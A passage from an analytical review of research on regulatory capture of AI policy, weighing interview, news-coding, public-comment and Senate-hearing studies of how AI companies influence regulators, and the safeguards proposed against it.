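These sums measure effort rather than success, and the companies do not all want the same thing. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, and AI safety standards were among its main subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Adding its spending to that of companies that oppose such standards would exaggerate the pressure for or against them.

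### The disagreement over the revolving door

Some interviewees described the revolving door as pervasive in Congress, where AI companies hire lobbying firms that employ former staffers. One recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. Two others mentioned Cédric O and Mistral. But two interviewees from US think tanks did not consider the revolving door a major issue at the time.

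Much of the disagreement was about timing. Interviewees who expected the problem to grow argued that companies would compete to hire the people who wrote the first AI rules, for their contacts as well as their knowledge. One compared AI with the young nuclear industry of the 1950s. This interviewee thought that few credible AI policy experts were both independent of industry and would stay out of it after a government job.

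In November 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had hired a former Army Secretary two months after he left the Pentagon. The hire shows that senior officials can move from government to AI companies, but not that he did the company any favours while in office.

Evidence of such favours is better outside AI. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, many of whom later work for firms that file patent applications. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were also more lenient towards other prospective employers. This leniency led to lower-quality patents, as measured by how often later patents cited them.

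The patent office makes many thousands of similar decisions, so researchers can compare how an examiner treats different firms. They could not do this for an AI regulator that issues a handful of rules, so the same favouritism could go unnoticed.

### Matching safeguards to mechanisms

Wei and colleagues drew on the interviews and earlier research to propose safeguards, which they describe as preliminary. The table gives the main ones.

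| Safeguard | Mechanisms it targets | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise in government and civil society | Information management, agenda-setting | Officials can check companies' claims for themselves |
| Funding and computing power independent of industry | Academic capture | Researchers can study large models without a company's support |
| Disclosure of lobbying, meetings and gifts | Advocacy, donations, media capture | Outsiders can see who has access to officials |
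| Limits on jobs after government | Revolving door | Officials have less reason to please future employers |
| Early access for civil society | Agenda-setting | Other groups can speak before a first draft fixes the terms of debate |
| Public advocates | Several | Someone is paid to argue for people who are otherwise unrepresented |

Expertise is the hardest of these to obtain without creating another problem. Governments would have to recruit many experts from better-paying AI companies, and strict limits on later jobs might put candidates off. Wei and colleagues therefore also suggest better pay and professional development for regulators, which would make staying more attractive.

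Most interviewees doubted that disclosure would be enough to curb industry influence. One in Europe expected publishing lobbyists' meetings to help slightly. A US think-tank executive had been to dinners that stretched the limits on gifts "to their broadest definition". Another American disagreed, saying the laws on disclosing lobbying and work for foreign governments were effective and strictly enforced.

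The 2026 elections gave the doubters some support. Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future that campaigns against stricter regulation, does not have to disclose its donors, according to the tracker Citation Needed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises reporting by The Intercept that Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

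Even full disclosure may not work as intended. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to compensate. Experienced officials may be more sceptical than the volunteers were, but the experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone.

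Limits on later employment can also have side effects. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by the economist Raymond Fisman and colleagues, examined US states that restricted lobbying by former legislators. After these laws took effect, fewer new candidates ran for office and sitting legislators were less likely to leave. This suggests that a long ban could deter good applicants from joining an AI agency, although the study concerned elected politicians rather than technical staff. It also did not test whether the laws made policy less favourable to industry.

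Existing limits may also be weaker than they look. An academic told the researchers that government ethics offices review conflicts of interest less rigorously in AI than in older fields because their staff do not know the industry or the kinds of jobs in it. Training them would be less burdensome than a longer ban and would not deter applicants.

A policy executive at a European think tank said that the period before anyone drafts a law is potentially the most important, and that powerful companies could be more involved than others at that stage. Including more groups would correct this, but could also slow down rulemaking, which already has trouble keeping pace with the technology.

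Many US states already have a public advocate, an official who represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. That official can usually argue for lower bills, but an advocate on AI would have to decide how much innovation to give up for safety or privacy, and members of the public disagree about that.

Many interviewees thought that targeted measures could do little about cultural capture. A law against gifts cannot stop an official from admiring the person who offered one. The suggestions for reducing cultural capture are modest, such as recruiting policymakers from more varied backgrounds and warning them about the problem.

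### What the counts measure

The numbers show how many interviews included someone identifying a mechanism as important, not how often companies used it. Interviewees could include mechanisms they only expected companies to use in future. Wei asked whether they had personally seen each mechanism, but the published counts do not separate those who had from those who had only heard about it.

Interviewees will also mention a familiar channel more often than an obscure one, whatever its effect. If every congressional office receives invitations to industry dinners, many interviewees will mention them, even if the dinners change nothing. A company that delayed a technical standard for a year might do more harm, but perhaps only a few people would know. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews and information overload in one, but this difference is weak evidence about which does more damage.

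The study also does not trace any US policy from a company's request to the final text, so it cannot show that industry influence changed a policy.

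## News reports, hearings and public comments: what the written record shows

Interviewees can describe what happens in private, but outsiders cannot easily check their accounts. Anyone can read a news report, a public comment or a hearing transcript, so researchers can count what these documents contain and others can dispute the count. However, the documents leave out much of what companies and officials do in private.

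### Twenty-seven mechanisms in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to list all the ways AI companies bend regulation, then looked for them in the press. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news stories about AI rules. They drew on these discussions and earlier research on capture, including by tobacco, oil and drug companies, to build a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories.

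| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door, officials owning a stake in a company they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards through industry groups, recruiting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws, bribery |
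| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, playing down risks, officials repeating industry's arguments |

The researchers then coded 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from a collection of 100 they had compiled. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025.

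Two members of the team read each article separately, marked any mechanisms they saw and copied out the supporting passages. They also noted narratives, meaning arguments for giving industry what it wants. If an article reported that a minister met AI executives privately and then called for a law to be delayed so that the country would not fall behind, a coder might mark a private meeting and a government adopting industry's framing, with "national interest" as the narrative.

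The team recorded 249 instances of the mechanisms and found at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. Epistemic and discourse influence appeared in 55 articles. Elusion of law was the next most prominent category. 17% of articles described companies disregarding existing laws and 14% described companies misinterpreting them, mainly laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Narratives appeared in 49 articles. The most common were that regulation stifles innovation (16%) and that it is red tape (15%), followed by appeals to the national interest and to competitiveness.

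The researchers deliberately filled their own collection with stories about regulation and attempts to shape the debate over it. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those articles but only 3% of the Reuters articles, and the revolving door appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Lobbying appeared in 12% of all 100 articles, but if 75 had come from the collection and 25 from Reuters, the figure would have been about 31%.

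None of these figures measures how often companies lobby. Reporters at a summit hear the speeches but not the private meetings, and lobbying may only make the news when someone investigates it. The low Reuters figure is therefore consistent with the heavy spending on AI lobbying in Washington.

### How far to trust the labels

The two coders initially marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles, had at least one in common in another 44, and had none in common in 35. They then settled their differences by discussion, and dropped a label if either coder still thought the evidence was insufficient.

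The coders helped develop the taxonomy, yet their labels did not overlap on a third of the articles, so another team might well produce quite different counts. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from, though, and discussion can correct simple oversights. In one disagreement, one coder labelled a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, as economic coercion of the German government, and the other did not. The team dropped the label and restricted the category to explicit threats.

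The study also counts law-breaking as a mechanism of capture. A company that trains a model on copyrighted books without permission may be breaking the law, but it has not changed the law. Lancieri and colleagues would call this evasion. Birhane and colleagues reply that repeated violations cast doubt on enforcement and may create a de facto law under which large AI companies escape scrutiny. That would be capture if the authorities failed to act because of industry influence, but a news report of a violation seldom shows this.

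Other labels require a judgement about the public interest, the first element of Carpenter's standard of proof. Coders marked "conflation of public and private interest" when someone irrationally presented a private gain as a public benefit. A coder must first decide that the public does not benefit before applying that label.

The coding form had no field for what happened to the policy, so the 249 instances are reports of possible influence rather than cases of capture. Birhane and colleagues call the study descriptive and say it does not measure the extent of capture or link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. Yet they conclude that their findings show the breadth and depth of regulatory capture, and that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. They also cite investigations by campaign groups, some of which trace lobbying over the AI Act in detail. Those investigations may support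 the call for urgency, but the coded articles alone cannot.

### Remedies from tobacco, drugs and oil

Birhane and colleagues look for remedies in the long struggles over older industries:

- **Tobacco.** They cite recommendations to separate public from private interests, set binding rules for officials' dealings with companies, and protect academic research from industry influence.
- **Drugs.** They point to a 2024 report on what AI regulators could learn from the US Food and Drug Administration. They also describe a 2021 campaign that pressed the US government to change its position on waiving international intellectual property rules for COVID-19 treatments and vaccines.
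- **Oil.** They cite a review that found strong evidence that climate activism can shift public opinion and media coverage, and moderate evidence that it can influence voting and what politicians say.

They emphasise campaigning because formal safeguards are hard to introduce once capture is well advanced. Captured officials have little reason to adopt rules that would limit their own dealings with industry. Public pressure, lawsuits, investigative journalism and independent audits do not depend on those officials' goodwill.

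The authors concede that such efforts have often failed to counter corporate power in the older industries. Tobacco is also an imperfect model for AI. Health officials want people to stop smoking and need little help from cigarette makers, whereas AI regulators need developers to give them access to models. Medicines are a closer parallel because a drug company must give the regulator its trial data before it can sell a new product.

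### Who supplies evidence to American agencies

US agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before issuing the final version. The comments show what companies, universities and campaigners each told the government about the same proposal. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used such comments to look for signs of information capture, legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for the advantage that well-resourced groups gain through information overload, especially with technical material.

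The researchers gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal dockets, the files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. All the dockets concerned AI and had led to some government response, such as a report or guidance. One of the paper's statistical models lists only 26 dockets. After removing duplicates, attachments shorter than two pages and some other material, the researchers had 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the citations and sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, which made up more than half.

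Longer comments tend to contain more citations, so the researchers used a model that compares commenters at equal length. It also allows for the fact that some organisations and dockets have more citations than others. In simplified form:

expected citations = 4.01 × commenter multiplier × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

For a comment of typical length, the expected number of citations is about 4.0 from a business and 2.40 times that, or about 9.6, from a university. Doubling a comment's length also multiplies the expected number by about 2.4, so a business would have to write about twice as much as a university to cite as many sources.

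| Commenter | Multiplier | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

The last four groups all cited significantly more than businesses did, but the differences among the four are not statistically significant. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses.

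Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, because earlier research had found this in the food industry. Instead, self-citation was common among all types of commenter. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, and 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations or coalitions.

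Preprints, papers released before peer review, made up 41.9% of citations to research. The share did not differ reliably between types of commenter, so ignoring preprints would not obviously favour or disadvantage industry. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities. The authors suggest this could reflect an attempt at information capture, but the business figure is based on only 75 citations.

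Companies cited less in their comments than other groups did, the opposite of what one would expect if they were using comments to overwhelm officials with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues therefore see little support for the view that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

### What citation counts miss

Information overload depends partly on volume, but the model compares comments of equal length, so it would not show whether companies overwhelmed officials with very long comments. It also measures citations per comment rather than total citations, and businesses submitted more comments than any other group (709).

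A company that cites few sources can still have an information advantage. A developer describing how its own unreleased model behaves may have no source to cite that officials could consult, and they cannot check the description without the developer's help. This would be closer to information management than to information overload.

Separating businesses from trade associations may also understate what industry supplies, because trade associations typically represent companies and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate that businesses did. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies write more informally and leave the legal argument to their associations.

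The paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who distinguishes "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice to a policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who widen the range of options. Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, and they call businesses issue advocates. But a campaign group can cite research, statutes and news reports that all support one policy. The researchers did not record which policies a comment endorsed or how it used its sources.

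The counts also can't show what changes officials' minds. In a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But Yackee and others have found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies may therefore cite less than other organisations and still get more of what they want.

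Agencies' citations of comments are also a poor guide to influence. Alexander Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. According to Tran and colleagues, he found that in roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Counting how often agencies cite companies would therefore overstate corporate influence.

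An older study of economically important rules, *When Will They Listen?*, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They did so more than half the time when a comment asked for clearer wording, but significantly less often when it asked for a change of substance. The figure is not directly comparable with Love's because it counts issues rather than citations. Neither study is specific to AI, and neither figure measures influence before a proposal appears, when a company can shape the draft and so not need the agency to change it later.

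### Shared beliefs in Senate hearings

Congressional hearings can come before any draft, while legislators are still deciding what the problem is. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on the oversight of AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped short passages of testimony by theme and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

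- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American AI companies advance the country's values and interests, which heavy regulation would endanger.

At the first hearing, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that AI tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification. Blumenthal also said he did not expect a pause in AI development, although some experts had called for one. In Leach's view, such beliefs lead legislators to dismiss strong regulation before they have properly considered it.

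This resembles agenda-setting, the channel that came up most often in Wei and colleagues' interviews. But Leach does not show that the senators got their beliefs from the companies. The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, an academic who had signed a public letter calling for a pause.

Leach was the only coder. The paper gives representative quotations rather than counts, so it is unclear how often witnesses or senators disagreed with the three beliefs. It says that witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and puts the number at ten of sixteen. But its appendix lists 21 witnesses and classes only eight purely as technology industry. Several others had worked in the industry or had ties to it.

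### Why the results seem to conflict

Birhane and colleagues report mechanisms of capture in 89 of 100 news articles, while Tran and colleagues see little sign of information capture in 2,664 public comments. Both can be right because they studied different channels. For example, a company could train a model on pirated books, warn in the press that regulation will kill innovation, and send an agency a short comment with two citations. News coverage of the company would add to the capture mechanisms Birhane and colleagues count, even though its comment would support Tran and colleagues' finding. Tran and colleagues cite the news study and Leach's paper when they write that industry has an enormous advantage in the media and in congressional testimony.

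The researchers also mean different things by capture. Birhane and colleagues count any of 27 mechanisms, whether or not a policy changed, while Tran and colleagues test for one specific advantage. By Birhane and colleagues' criteria, a business comment that complained of "red tape" could count as a sign of capture however few sources it cited. Neither study measured capture by Wei and colleagues' stricter definition, because neither examined policy outcomes.
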